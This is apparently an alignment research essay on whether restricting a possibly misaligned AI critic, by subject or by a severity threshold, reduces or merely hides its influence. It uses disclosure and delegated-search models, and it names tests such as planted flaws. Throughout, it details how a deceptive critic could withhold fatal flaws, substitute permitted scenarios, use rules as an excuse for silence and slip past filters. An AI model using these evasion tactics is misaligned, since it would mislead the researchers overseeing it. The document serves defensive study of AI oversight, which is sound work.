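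When fewer than a third or more than two-thirds of the patients need treatment, each unit gained in the worst case means a unit lost in the best case. A partial restriction is then never better than both using the AI fully and not using it at all, so the designer should choose one of those two. This suggests that partial restrictions on a critic may be most useful when the team is undecided. The comparison with a research critic is imperfect, partly because Fudenberg and Liang's designer limits what the AI may learn about, not which true reports it may make, and their worst case assumes that the facts, too, are as unfavorable as possible.

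### Reduced and hidden influence

A restriction reduces the critic's influence if it improves the worst outcome, which is the value of the research when the critic is misaligned and does as much harm as the rules allow. R2 raises this value from 0 to 6. In the medical example, using the smaller group also improves the worst outcome, although it halves the benefit of an aligned AI.

A restriction hides the critic's influence if it leaves the worst outcome unchanged but makes a misaligned critic harder for the team to detect. R1 fits this definition because the worst outcome is still 0 and the rule gives a misaligned critic a legitimate reason not to mention b1.

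Suppose the team thinks there is a 10% chance that its critic is misaligned. It adopts B and later discovers b1 by itself. With no restriction, an honest critic would have reported b1 with probability 0.9, and a misaligned one would never have reported it. By Bayes' rule, the critic's silence about b1 raises the chance that it is misaligned from 10% to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or about 53%. Under R1, neither kind of critic could have reported b1, so the silence is not evidence and the estimate stays at 10%. The team might still become suspicious if it noticed that a1 had been easy to repair, but it has lost one of its best clues. Under R2, an honest critic could have reported b1, so the same discovery would again raise the estimate to about 53%.

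The worst outcome depends on which flaws the proposals might have. If b1 had a 1 in 200 chance of causing a catastrophe, R2 would forbid even an honest critic from reporting that risk. A team that claims a rule reduces influence therefore has to specify the range of cases it considered, and the worst outcome has to improve across all of them, not just in the case that prompted the rule.

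## When a restriction reduces the critic's influence

The likelihood threshold R2 protected the team in the example of proposals A and B, but the case for restrictions would be stronger if a rule worked for a whole range of scenarios and for any aims the critic might have. Two results, one from economics and one from computer science, come close to giving such a rule. One concerns people who can prove only part of what they know, and the other people who search for a solution on someone else's behalf. Neither is about AI critics, and both need conditions that a critic may not meet.

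### Limiting the choice of evidence

*The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure* (Fishman and Hagerty, 1990) studies a party that can verifiably disclose some, but not all, of its private information. The paper shows that limiting the party's choice of what to disclose can make the disclosures more informative and lead to better decisions.

In *Selected Facts*, Antić and Chakraborty (2022) summarise how this works. A sender has several signals, each favorable or unfavorable, and can reveal only one. She wants the receiver to believe that many of them are favorable, whatever the truth. The receiver puts the signals in an order, which can be arbitrary. If she reveals the third signal, he concludes that the first two were unfavorable, since otherwise she would have revealed one of those.

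In a version with a critic, a proposal has three components: labels, sensors and training. Each has a serious flaw with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The team should drop the proposal if at least two components are flawed and keep it otherwise. The critic knows which components are flawed, but the team has time to verify a report on only one. The critic wants the team to drop the proposal.

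If the critic can choose freely, it shows a flaw whenever there is one, which happens in seven of the eight equally likely cases. At least two components are flawed in four of those seven, so the team does best to drop the proposal when it sees a flaw. The team is then right in five of the eight cases, or 62.5% of the time.

Now suppose the team reads reports in the order labels, sensors, training. A reported flaw in the labels leaves a 75% chance that something else is flawed too, so the team drops the proposal. A reported flaw in the sensors implies that the labels were sound, which leaves a 50% chance of a second flaw, and the team keeps the proposal. A reported flaw in training implies that there are no others. A critic that has found a flaw in the labels will therefore show it, and the team is right 75% of the time. The team would do equally well with a simpler rule that the critic must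 report only on the labels.

These figures assume that the team knows the critic's aim. The table shows how often the team decides correctly if the critic has a different aim but the team still reads reports the same way.

| Arrangement | Critic wants the proposal dropped | Critic wants it kept | Honest critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 62.5% | 62.5% | 100% |
| Fixed order | 75% | 50% | 87.5% |
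| Labels only | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The fixed order fails badly against a critic that wants the proposal kept. If the labels, sensors and training are all flawed, this critic shows only the flaw in training. The team concludes that the labels and sensors are sound and keeps the proposal, though none of its three components works. The labels-only rule avoids this weakness because it gives the critic no choice to exploit.

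But the labels-only rule makes the team much less accurate if the critic is honest. With a free choice, an honest critic could show a flaw when at least two components are flawed and a sound component otherwise, and the team would always be right. If the critic is misaligned with probability m, the team is right with probability 1 − 0.375m under free choice, so the labels-only rule is better only when m is above 2/3, and a team that suspicious might reasonably question whether to consult the critic at all.

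### When the rule helps and when it doesn't

The result holds only if the sender cannot lie about what she shows and cannot show everything. The receiver must also know which signals she could have shown and, under a fixed order, which way she wants to push him.

The effect of a restriction also depends on what the receiver has to decide. In the example, if a single flaw were enough to drop the proposal, a critic that wanted it dropped would show a flaw whenever one existed. The team would then be right every time under free choice, but only 87.5% of the time under the labels-only rule. This version is closer to the builder and breaker game, where one good counterexample is enough. If a team uses a critic only to attack proposals, and is sure that the critic wants to attack them, it has little reason to limit which flaw the critic shows.

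*Persuasion Through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2022) gives a more general reason for caution. In its model, a product has two attributes and the seller can disclose only one. For a broad class of distributions, the buyer is better off when the seller discloses whichever attribute is better for the sale than when the seller picks one at random, provided the buyer expects this selection.

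Suppose each attribute is uniform between 0 and 1, and the buyer wants to estimate their sum. If the seller discloses one at random, the buyer learns nothing about the other, which has a variance of 1/12. If the seller discloses the higher one, the buyer also learns that the other is lower, and its remaining variance averages 1/24. A rule that forced the seller to pick at random would therefore double the buyer's expected squared error. This assumes the buyer knows that the seller is selecting, and a team may not know this about its critic.

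In a later version of their paper, Antić and Chakraborty (2024) let the receiver decide in advance which facts are admissible. Their sender is more powerful than Fishman and Hagerty's because he commits to a reporting policy before he learns the facts and can attach a recommendation to the fact he reveals. In the three-component example, such a critic could pair each case that has fewer than two flaws with one that has two or more and shares the state of one component. It would report the state of that shared component and recommend dropping the proposal. The team would consider both cases in the pair equally likely and have no reason to refuse. It would therefore always drop the proposal and be right only half the time, no better than with no report.

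Under the labels-only rule, the team would still be right 75% of the time. Antić and Chakraborty prove that if the sender must reveal the values of a set number of aspects of the state, and the state can be any combination of the aspects, the receiver does best to choose in advance which aspects the sender reveals. They compare this to imposing a topic of discussion. The receiver can choose the best topic without predicting the sender's arguments.

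Outside that class of problems, the receiver may want to leave the sender some freedom. One of Antić and Chakraborty's examples is a sender who can prove that he has weapons of mass destruction but can't prove that he has none. An AI critic is usually in this position, since it can demonstrate a flaw in the labels but can rarely demonstrate that there are none. Antić and Chakraborty's general advice is to reduce the variety of arguments that the sender can make in different states. This may still apply to critics, but fixing a topic might not be the best way to do it.

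### Searching on someone else's behalf

A rule about subjects ignores how useful a report is, but the second result concerns a rule about quality. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) is about a principal who needs a solution and an agent who searches for one. For example, a regulator may have to wait for two companies to propose a structure for their merger, and the companies will look for one that benefits them.

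The agent examines n options, drawn independently from the same distribution. Each has a value x to the principal and a value y to the agent. The agent proposes one option, and the principal, who never sees the others, accepts or rejects it. The principal doesn't pay the agent. If the principal accepts nothing, both get 0. Before the search begins, the principal announces which options are acceptable.

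Kleinberg and Kleinberg compare the result with what the principal would get by examining the same n options directly and taking the best. Beyhaghi and Cai (2023) call the loss from using an agent the "delegation gap" in their survey *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*. For a team, the benchmark is seeing every scenario the critic found and picking the most useful one.

The rule sets a threshold θ, the median of the distribution of the best of n options, and the principal accepts any option worth at least θ. (If any single value has positive probability, the principal may have to accept only options worth strictly more than θ.) In expectation, the principal then gets at least half of the benchmark, regardless of how the agent's values relate to the principal's. The principal has to know n and the distribution of x, but doesn't have to know y. Kleinberg and Kleinberg suggest that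 it's more important to know how much effort the agent put into the search than how much the agent gains from the proposal.

They also prove that a more elaborate exchange of messages would not help a principal who ends up with one option, because the principal can get the same outcome by setting a suitable range of acceptable options and receiving a single proposal. In this model, a team that will choose only one scenario gains nothing by first asking its critic for rankings or explanations. The proof does not cover a team that uses several scenarios at once.

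### The gambler and the prophet

The proof relies on prophet inequalities, which are results about a gambler who sees random prizes one at a time. After each prize, the gambler must either take it and stop, or give it up for good. A prophet who could see all the prizes in advance would take the largest. Ester Samuel-Cahn showed in 1984 that a gambler who takes the first prize above a well-chosen threshold gets, on average, at least half as much as the prophet.

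Delegation matches the gambler's problem if we order the agent's n options from its favorite to its least favorite. The agent proposes the first option the principal will accept, just as a gambler with a threshold takes the first prize that meets it. The gambler's guarantee holds for any order of the prizes, so the principal's guarantee holds for any preferences the agent has.

The argument for one half is short. Because θ is the median of the best option, there is a 50% chance that at least one option passes, in which case the principal gets at least θ. The principal often gets more than θ. For any given option, there is at least a 50% chance that none of the others passes, and if this one does pass, the agent has to propose it. The principal then gets the full excess over θ. Together these give

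expected accepted value ≥ ½θ + ½ Σ E[max(xᵢ − θ, 0)]

where the sum runs over all n options. The best option can't be worth more than θ plus the sum of all the excesses, so its expected value is at most twice the right-hand side.

In general, no rule can guarantee the team more than half of what it would expect if it could see every scenario. Kleinberg and Kleinberg show this with options that are mostly mediocre and occasionally superb, and an agent who prefers the mediocre ones. Suppose a critic examines ten scenarios, each of which is worth 100 to the team with probability 1 in 1,000 and otherwise worth 1. A team that could see all ten would expect about 1.99. If the team accepts any proposal, the critic always finds a mediocre scenario to propose and the team gets 1. If the team accepts only superb scenarios, it gets 100 about 1% of the time, for an average of about 1. Other rules do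 barely better.

With a threshold, the guarantee rises to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, if the agent's preferences are unrelated to the principal's. If the principal can also see y, what each proposal is worth to the agent, and demands a higher x when y is higher, the guarantee approaches 74.5% as n grows. A team should probably not count on these higher figures, because a critic that wants to mislead it is likely to prefer the least useful scenarios.

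### Ten scenarios and a hostile critic

Suppose the critic examines ten scenarios whose severities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A scenario's value to the team equals its severity. The critic must propose one, and it proposes the least severe scenario the rules allow.

Without a rule, the team gets the smallest of ten uniform numbers, which averages 1/11, or about 0.09. If it could search by itself, it would get the largest, which averages 10/11, or about 0.91.

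With a threshold θ, at least one scenario passes with probability 1 − θ¹⁰, and whatever the critic proposes is worth at least θ. The team therefore expects at least θ(1 − θ¹⁰), which is highest at a threshold of about 0.79, where the team is guaranteed an expected value of at least 0.71. The exact expected value with this critic is about 0.78, because the least severe scenario above the threshold usually exceeds it somewhat. The general recipe would set the threshold at the median of the largest severity, which is 0.93. Half the time, no scenario would pass, and the team would expect only 0.48. That is still more than half of 0.91, but a team that knows the distribution can do better.

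| Rule | Honest critic | Hostile critic that must propose | Hostile critic that may stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Threshold of 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0 |

If the critic must propose something, the threshold does reduce its influence. The worst outcome rises from 0.09 to 0.78, and the gap between the honest and the hostile critic shrinks from 0.82 to 0.06. The outcome with an honest critic falls by only 0.07, because in some cases nothing passes and the team hears about no scenario. The threshold is worth using if the team thinks there is more than about a 9% chance that the critic is hostile, while the labels-only rule needed a chance of more than two in three. The two examples measure different things, but they suggest that restricting a critic by the quality of its reports sacrifices much less than restricting it by their subject.

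The last column shows the main difficulty. If a critic prefers to say nothing and is allowed to, the team gets 0 under either rule. The threshold then has no benefit, and it still makes an honest critic slightly less useful.

### Judging how severe a scenario is

Kleinberg and Kleinberg assume that the principal knows the value of any option the agent proposes. A regulator can perhaps estimate how a merger will affect prices. A team that reads a scenario about a future AI system has much less evidence to judge it by, and the critic picks the scenario.

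The team's small errors matter more when the critic can choose among scenarios. Suppose the team wrongly passes 5% of the scenarios that fall below the 0.79 threshold, and the critic can tell which ones. The chance that the team would wrongly pass at least one of the critic's ten scenarios is about 33%. If the critic examines 100 scenarios, the chance is about 98%, and the threshold barely restricts the critic.

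Severity may also be the wrong thing to judge. In the example of A and B, flaw a1 was real, and a team judging only severity might give it a high score. But in the earlier outcome table, reporting a1 lowered the value of the research by 6 because it led the team to choose B. The guarantee is about a scenario's value to the team after everything the scenario leads the team to do, which is much harder to estimate than severity.

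The best reply is that the rule still gives a guarantee when errors are bounded. If the team's estimates are never off by more than 0.1, it can lower the threshold to 0.71. Any scenario with a true severity of at least 0.81 will then pass, and any scenario that passes will have a true severity of at least 0.61. The guarantee becomes 0.61 × (1 − 0.81¹⁰), or about 0.54, which is well below the 0.71 guaranteed with exact estimates but much higher than 0.09. It is doubtful that a team could keep its errors that small for scenarios about untested systems, though this is more plausible for scenarios that come with a toy program or a proof. A threshold on severity therefore probably needs a restriction to checkable scenarios as well.

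The team may not have to verify everything, either. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a listener who must decide whether to accept a request based on two aspects but can check at most one. The speaker sends a message, and a rule determines which aspect the listener checks and whether to accept the request. A team could require the critic to claim both that a failure is severe and that it is hard to repair, then check one of the claims at random. To pass off a1, the critic would have to lie about the repair rather than leave it out, and the team would catch the lie half the time.

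### Knowing how many scenarios the critic examined

The right threshold depends on n, the number of scenarios the critic examined. If the team overestimates n, many reports will be empty. For example, if the team sets the threshold for ten scenarios but the critic examined only three, at least one scenario passes only about half the time, and the guarantee falls from 0.71 to 0.40.

Underestimating how many scenarios the critic examined does less harm in the uniform example, because every scenario that passes is still worth at least 0.79. It can do far more harm when very valuable scenarios are rare. In the earlier example, a scenario is worth 100 with probability 1 in 1,000 and 1 otherwise. A team that believes the critic examined ten scenarios might as well accept anything, and gets a scenario worth 1. If the critic actually examined 1,000, there was a 63% chance that it found a scenario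 worth 100. A team that knew this would accept only a scenario worth 100, for an expected value of about 63.

The team runs the critic on its own computers, so it can count the scenarios the critic writes down, but the critic may also consider and discard others without writing them out. The team could instead generate the scenarios with a separate system and have the critic only choose among them. It would then know exactly how many scenarios the critic chose from (n), but it would miss any failure that only the critic could have thought of.

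In another of Kleinberg and Kleinberg's models, the principal doesn't need to know n. The principal and the agent both know the options and their values, but not which options are feasible. Option i is worth xᵢ to the principal and is feasible with probability pᵢ, and it costs the agent cᵢ to find out whether it is. The principal accepts a feasible option only if xᵢ − cᵢ/pᵢ is above a threshold. The principal again gets at least half of what it could get by searching alone, after subtracting the cost of the search.

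For a critic, the list could contain standard types of failure, and an option would be feasible if the proposal has that failure. Suppose one type is worth 0.9, occurs half the time and takes 0.1 units of effort to investigate. Its score is 0.9 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.7. Another type is worth 0.95, occurs one time in ten and takes 0.05 units of effort, so its score is 0.95 − 0.05/0.1 = 0.45. With a threshold of 0.6, the critic would have no reason to investigate the second type. If the critic can investigate only a limited number of types, Kleinberg and Kleinberg's guarantee falls from 50% to about 32%.

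The model assumes that each investigation is worthwhile for the agent too, and it doesn't generalize far. Beyhaghi and Cai report that Bechtel, Dughmi and Patel (2022) found no fixed fraction that a principal can always secure when each option can have more than two outcomes and is costly to examine. Letting the principal share the cost restores a guarantee in some cases, and a team that pays for all of the critic's computing time has in a sense already done this. But real failures rarely fit a list of known types with known values, and the most important ones may not be on any list.

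### Giving the critic a reason to speak

In Kleinberg and Kleinberg's model, the agent never loses from an accepted proposal, which is worth at least 0 to it, while a rejection or silence is worth exactly 0. This fits merging companies well, since they get nothing unless the regulator approves something. It does not fit a critic that wants the team to adopt proposal B. That critic is worse off if the team learns about B's fatal flaw b1 than if it stays silent, so no threshold will get it to report b1.

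The obvious remedy is to penalize empty reports. The developers could do this in training, or the team could stop using critics that return too many. If the team knows the distribution of severities, it can calculate how often an honest critic would have nothing to report. In the ten-scenario example, nothing passes the 0.79 threshold about 9.5% of the time, so an honest critic would return three empty reports in a row less than once in 1,000 times. If the team could be sure that the critic had something to report, it could also discourage silence by treating it as bad news, as in the economists' unravelling argument.

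The penalty for silence has to be larger than what the critic loses by speaking. Suppose the critic loses an amount equal to the severity of an accepted scenario, and loses 0.9 if it stays silent. It then speaks whenever it has a scenario with a severity between the threshold of 0.79 and 0.9, which is about 69% of the time. In another 22% of cases, all of its scenarios above the threshold have severities above 0.9, so it accepts the penalty and stays silent when the team most needs the report. A penalty of 1 would be enough here, but a team can't calculate the right penalty for a critic whose aims it doesn't know. A critic that cares about which proposal wins and not about its own reward might accept any penalty.

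An honest critic with nothing to report would also be penalized, and might start to exaggerate weak scenarios to avoid the penalty. The threshold limits this if the team can judge severity, so the remedy for silence also depends on the premise that the team can do this.

The team could instead make use of what the critic wants by refusing to adopt any proposal until the critic has reported a failure in it above the threshold and the team has repaired that failure. A critic that favors B then gains nothing from saying that B has no failures, because the team would not adopt B. If b1 is the only failure in B above the threshold, the critic has to reveal it or give up on B, and the team is safe from b1 either way.

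The team doesn't need to know which proposal the critic favors for this to work, but the arrangement has two weaknesses. If B has another severe failure that the team can repair, the critic can report that one and still hide b1. The critic can also block A by reporting nothing about it, and a proposal with no severe failure could never qualify, even with an honest critic. The second weakness is less serious if almost every proposal has a severe failure, but an honest critic would then have the most trouble finding one in the best proposals.

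## When a restriction only hides the critic's influence

Limiting the critic's topics or setting a severity threshold can improve the worst outcome if the team can judge the critic's reports and the critic has a reason to make them. Otherwise, a misaligned critic may be able to do as much harm as before and be harder to catch. This can happen in four ways, which need different remedies.

### Substitution

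When programmers forbid an AI's preferred way of reaching a goal, the AI may settle on the most similar way they didn't forbid. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains alignment concepts, describes an AI that is meant to make people happy and plans to give them heroin. When the programmers penalize heroin, the AI turns to cocaine. When they penalize every prohibited drug, it plans research into a new one. They then penalize forcing any psychoactive drug on people, and after some more patches the AI plans an advertising campaign for heroin. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* warns that the replacement may be just as dangerous as the banned strategy.

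A critic can replace a forbidden scenario with any permitted one that moves the team's choice the same way. The likelihood threshold R2 protected proposal A because a1 was the critic's only way to turn the team against it. Suppose A has another easily repaired flaw, a2, with a 1 in 50 chance of causing a failure. R2 permits a2, so the critic reports it without mentioning the repair, and the team moves to B, as it would have with no rule. The critic is also harder to suspect, because a 1 in 50 chance of failure seems a much better reason to abandon a proposal than a 1 in 100,000 chance.

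This argument assumes that the critic picks scenarios for their effect on the team, that the permitted set contains one with the effect it wants, and that the critic can find it. Arbital gives similar conditions for the problem it describes, including a domain so rich that nobody can list all the options near the forbidden one. Tic-tac-toe is not that rich. If programmers forbid an AI to play in the center, they can check that none of the other eight squares is strategically almost the same. The law is a richer domain, and when it forbids a profitable practice, businesses often adopt a close variant that obeys the letter of the rule.

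The number of permitted scenarios the critic needs depends on how often a scenario would work. Suppose each admissible scenario against A has a 5% chance of turning the team towards B, independently of the others. With 100 scenarios to choose from, the critic has a 99% chance of finding at least one that works. A rule that excludes 60 of them lowers this only to 87%, and even 14 scenarios give the critic about an even chance. The chance falls to 23% only when the rule leaves about five.

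The variety of the remaining scenarios matters as much as their number. If all 40 are versions of four underlying failures, and every version of a failure affects the team in the same way, the critic's chance is only 19%. ARC's worst-case rule allows a lot of variety. For example, banning Bayes-net scenarios would hardly have restricted a breaker, because Christiano and colleagues found similar counterexamples with other simple models.

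One commenter on Arbital's article agreed with the reasoning but thought it counted only against systems that maximize something and are then patched with a list of penalties. The commenter argued that nobody reasonable would build one. A team can likewise avoid lists of forbidden subjects. It could use a fixed menu of 16 failures, which allows only 32 possible single reports about two proposals, and decide in advance how to respond to each report. It could also set a threshold for how useful a report must be. Kleinberg and Kleinberg's guarantee holds whichever passing report the critic chooses, so substituting one passing report for another doesn't break it.

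Substitution is therefore a strong argument against banning subjects or types of scenario when many scenarios remain, but a weak one against a short menu of permitted scenarios or a threshold on value that the team can apply accurately. R2 is neither a short menu nor a threshold on value, since a likely failure can still be a poor reason to abandon a proposal.

### An excuse for silence

R1 permits only scenarios about sensor tampering, so an honest critic and a misaligned one both say nothing about b1. If the team later discovers the flaw, it can't infer anything about the critic's aims from that silence. The rule also creates the kind of doubt that stops unravelling.

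A rule can give a critic an excuse for withholding a report even if it doesn't clearly forbid that report. Suppose b1 involves both what the model learns and a faulty sensor, and there is a 50% chance that an honest critic would take R1 to forbid reporting it. An honest critic that reports 90% of the flaws it is allowed to report would then report b1 only 45% of the time. If the team initially thinks there is a 10% chance that its critic is misaligned, discovering that the critic didn't report b1 raises this to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.55), or about 17%. Without the restriction, it would have risen to 53%. R2 can provide a similar excuse, because a critic that withheld b1 could claim to have estimated its chance at 1 in 200.

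A restriction also makes an honest critic easier to imitate. In Fudenberg and Liang's model, the misaligned AI sends each message as often as the aligned one would, so the designer cannot distinguish them by message frequency alone. To match an honest critic's record, an unrestricted misaligned critic would have to report some training failures, perhaps including some that hurt the proposals it favors. Under R1, honest critics report no training failures, so the misaligned critic loses nothing by doing the same.

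A fair objection is that the critic's silence never warned the team about b1. Until the team finds b1, silence could also mean that B has no training flaw. R1 takes away a clue that the team can use only after such a discovery, which it may seldom make.

That is true of a single decision, but a team that consults the same critic many times needs to learn from the critic's record. R1 also removes some legitimate reassurance. If B has a 50% chance of a training flaw and the critic has a 10% chance of withholding, an unrestricted critic's silence lowers the chance of a flaw to about 16%, while under R1 the chance stays at 50%.

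The argument follows directly from Bayes' rule for restrictions by subject, and seems hard to dispute there. It applies less to thresholds, where the critic has a believable excuse only for flaws near or below the limit. It doesn't apply to the listed classes of failure that the critic has a duty to report, because the critic would have to lie to hide a flaw in one of them.

### Blind spots in the rules

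Arbital concludes that an AI should choose from a list of approved options rather than from anything not forbidden. For a critic, an approved list limits substitution, but the team can list only the kinds of failure it has thought of. If the most important failures depend on something the team doesn't understand, they will probably be missing from the list.

ARC's transistor case is a failure of this kind. The AI that runs the SmartVault has discovered something about the physics of transistors that no human knows, and this lets it corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to people.

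Several restrictions would keep a critic from describing this attack. A list of known software vulnerabilities doesn't include it. A likelihood threshold would probably exclude it if people estimated the likelihood, because under the physics they know, the memory has almost no chance of failing that way. A rule that people must be able to check each step would exclude it because nobody can follow the physics. R1 would permit it if the team defined sensor tampering by its result, but not if the team listed the tampering methods it knew about.

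Christiano and colleagues compared two future AI systems to show why people might not keep up with AI even if AI assistants teach them. One is a stronger version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the other can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second could be much more expensive to train. A team that adds a class of failure to its list only after it understands the science could similarly stay behind its critic.

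John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, makes a broader argument in his 2023 post *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* He expects the client's ignorance to be the main limit on outsourcing alignment research to AI. He illustrates this with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The client doesn't understand why this is impossible, and an expert who concealed the problem might satisfy her better than one who explained it.

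In his example, somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. A colleague examines the model's internals and finds that it is only predicting what text would usually follow such a question. Their boss is glad that the model isn't trying to deceive them and trusts the answer, although it has nothing to do with whether the plan is good. The check for deception worked, but nobody had thought to check for this other failure. Trial and error wouldn't help either, because nobody involved knows that anything has gone wrong.

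Wentworth also discusses user interfaces, and his point applies to restrictions. He describes an aeroplane with identical levers for the flaps and the landing gear, placed side by side. Pilots kept retracting the gear by accident as they came in to land, until somebody put a small rubber wheel on the gear lever. The fix was simple, but the designer had to know which mistake to prevent. A team that writes rules for a critic likewise needs to know which alignment mistakes to prevent.

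Jonathan Paulson objected that the post's argument proves too much, since Tim Cook could not design an iPhone by himself, yet Apple makes them. Wentworth replied that outsourcing usually works because the buyer could do each part of the work, the product is fairly standard, or the buyer only needs to keep up appearances. Steven Byrnes pointed out that if people can't recognize a good idea, they will also fail without AI. Wentworth answered that people who want to outsource the problem have usually not tried very hard to understand it.

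Vanessa Kosoy's objection matters most for a critic. She argued that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, so people can get some value from an expert who knows more than they do. This is a good reason to consult an unrestricted critic. If the team restricts the critic by subject, it has to decide which scenarios to allow before anyone has read them. To allow the right ones, it has to anticipate the failures itself, which is the harder task it wanted the critic to do.

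The best answer to the blind-spot argument is that people can describe in general terms what they don't know. ARC wrote the transistor case without knowing any of the physics. A team could permit any scenario with a clearly bad result, whatever the cause, and test the result instead of the explanation. If the critic claims a harmless-looking sequence of actions will corrupt the memory, engineers can run it on a spare machine and compare the memory before and after. This would work for some failures of existing hardware, but much less well for a flaw like b1, which depends on what a future system would learn.

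How much a team loses by restricting a critic also depends on the critic's ability. In 2023, another commenter on Wentworth's post gave ChatGPT a description of the ELK problem, asked it for solutions, and then asked how a misaligned SmartVault might defeat them. The commenter acknowledged that neither the solutions nor the failures were new, so restricting ChatGPT to a list of familiar classes would have lost almost nothing. The loss grows as critics become able to find unfamiliar failures, and by then the team has more reason both to consult them and to restrict them. The blind-spot argument is therefore strongest against rules that list causes, and for very capable critics it is probably the most serious of the four.

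### False assurance

A filter might also lead people to trust its results too much. They may overestimate the importance of a scenario that passes, or the safety of a proposal when no scenario against it passes. No experiment seems to have tested either effect with an AI critic, but there is some evidence from other settings.

In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues studied what happens when fact-checkers put warnings on only some false headlines. In one experiment, 1,568 social media users saw 32 political headlines, half of them false, and said which they would consider sharing. One group saw no labels and would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. Another group saw the word "FALSE" on 12 of the 16 false headlines. This group would consider sharing 16.1% of the labelled headlines, but 36.2% of the false headlines without a label.

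The experimenters had told the group with warnings that an unlabelled headline might be either true or unchecked, but 38% of the group said afterwards that they thought the unlabelled headlines had been verified. Trusting these headlines somewhat more was reasonable, because 16 of the 20 were true, compared with half of the full set. Pennycook and colleagues also use a mathematical model to show that a perfectly rational reader would become more confident in a headline without a warning. But readers also trusted the unlabelled false headlines more. A team using R1 would have even less reason to treat the critic's silence as approval, because the rule keeps the critic from reporting any training failure.

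Two studies of AI-generated images found a similar effect. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed Instagram-style posts to 877 people in Germany. Labelling some of the images slightly raised trust in the unlabelled ones, by about a fifth as much as it lowered trust in the labelled AI images. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments with 11,044 respondents, in which partial labelling also made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

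People who trust a source too much may also check it less. *Counting the Bandages*, a 2026 paper on measuring the time AI saves, reports a test of this on reviewers that appear to have been prompted language models, not people. When the experimenters said a drafter's error rate was 3%, although it was really 30%, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. When they gave the true rate, every reviewer looked something up and no wrong figure got through. Reviewers who looked up a line that exposed an error always corrected it, so the harm came entirely from skipped checks. A team that believes its critic's scenarios have passed a strict filter might skip checks for the same reason.

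A filter can also be weaker than it looks if it shares the critic's biases. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the AI found no problems with its own critique but flagged several in critiques written by people. With only one paper, this difference could easily be chance, or the AI's critique may have been better. Still, a team that uses a copy of the critic as its filter shouldn't assume the filter is an independent check.

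A good filter does make the scenarios that pass more reliable, so it is reasonable for the team to trust them more. Researchers who wrote a filter also know its limits better than a news reader knows the habits of fact-checkers. The only open question is how much extra trust is too much. False assurance is plausible, but it has not been shown for AI critics, and the effects on readers' trust in unlabelled items were fairly small. It also seems to be the easiest of the four problems to fix.

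### Replies and the arguments they meet

The fix for false assurance is to record, for each proposal and class of failure, whether the critic reported a failure, looked and found none, or was not allowed to report. Pennycook and colleagues tested something similar with a third group, who also saw "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true headlines. This group would have shared 26.9% of the unlabelled false headlines, slightly less than people who saw no labels. The proportion who thought the unlabelled headlines had been verified fell from 38% to 16%.

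A record of exclusions doesn't remove the critic's excuse, because the entry for training failures under R1 would be the same for an honest critic and a misaligned one. The team could instead have the critic write every scenario it finds, including the forbidden ones, to a sealed file that nobody opens until the team has chosen a proposal. If someone later discovers b1 and it isn't in the file, the omission is again evidence against the critic. The file can't influence that choice, but it could influence the next one.

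Publishing the rules partly answers the blind-spot argument, since outside researchers may notice a class of failure that the team forgot. It helps little with failures that nobody understands. It also does little to prevent false assurance, since many of the headline readers knew the labelling rule and still misread a missing label. Publication shouldn't help the critic much, because it already has to know the rules to follow them.

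Setting the rules before anyone knows the proposals prevents a different abuse of the excuse. If the critic helps write the rules after reading B, it can argue for a subject that excludes b1. Researchers attached to a proposal could do the same without meaning to. But older rules reflect an older understanding of what can go wrong, so this remedy may make blind spots worse.

Varying the rules also weakens the critic's excuse for silence. If the team picks sensor tampering or training at random as the permitted subject each round, there is a 7 in 8 chance that the critic will be allowed to report b1 at least once in three rounds. Its silence in such a round counts as evidence. But variation can make substitution easier. If the critic has a 40% chance of finding a scenario that would turn the team against A within any one subject, it has a 78% chance of finding at least one across three independent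 subjects. A team that varies the rules should therefore not drop a proposal after a single bad round.

The remaining reply is to let the critic search a narrow area while people search the rest. This can reduce the harm that the excuse allows, because the team no longer depends on the critic for scenarios the rule excludes. If people had a 30% chance of finding b1 without help, the worst outcome under R1 would rise from 0 to 3 on the earlier scale, where A is worth 10. The improvement comes from the human search, which would be useful even without a critic, but a narrow critic may free some researchers to do it. Human search also helps with blind spots that come from a careless list, but it can't find the transistor attack, which the critic isn't permitted to propose and people don't know to look for.

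## Tests that could tell reduced influence from hidden influence

A team with one critic whose aims are unknown can't directly observe how much harm the critic would do if it were misaligned, or how easily it would escape notice. The team can learn something about both by testing the critic on flaws the team already knows about, asking for the same criticism many times, requiring answers the team can check later, or consulting a second critic. A capable critic could get around each of these tests, and some restrictions make the tests less useful.

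### Planted flaws

The team can insert flaws into proposals it understands well and count how many the critic reports. Some of the flaws should fall inside the permitted set and some outside it. Suppose the team plants 50 flaws about sensor tampering and 50 about training. With no restriction, the critic reports 40 of each. Under R1, which permits only scenarios about sensor tampering, it reports 40 of the sensor flaws and none of the training flaws. The team has learned that it loses 40 useful reports under R1, but it has learned nothing about the critic's aims from their absence, because R1 forbids them.

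The team can learn more from the flaws that the critic is allowed to report, provided it compares proposals. A critic that reports 60% of these flaws could be honest but mediocre. If it reports 80% of the flaws in proposal A but only 40% of similar flaws in proposal B, it may be protecting B. With 50 flaws in each proposal, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. To distinguish 80% from 70% reliably, however, the team would need about 290 flaws in each proposal, and it would have to assign the flaws to proposals at random so that B's are not simply harder to spot.

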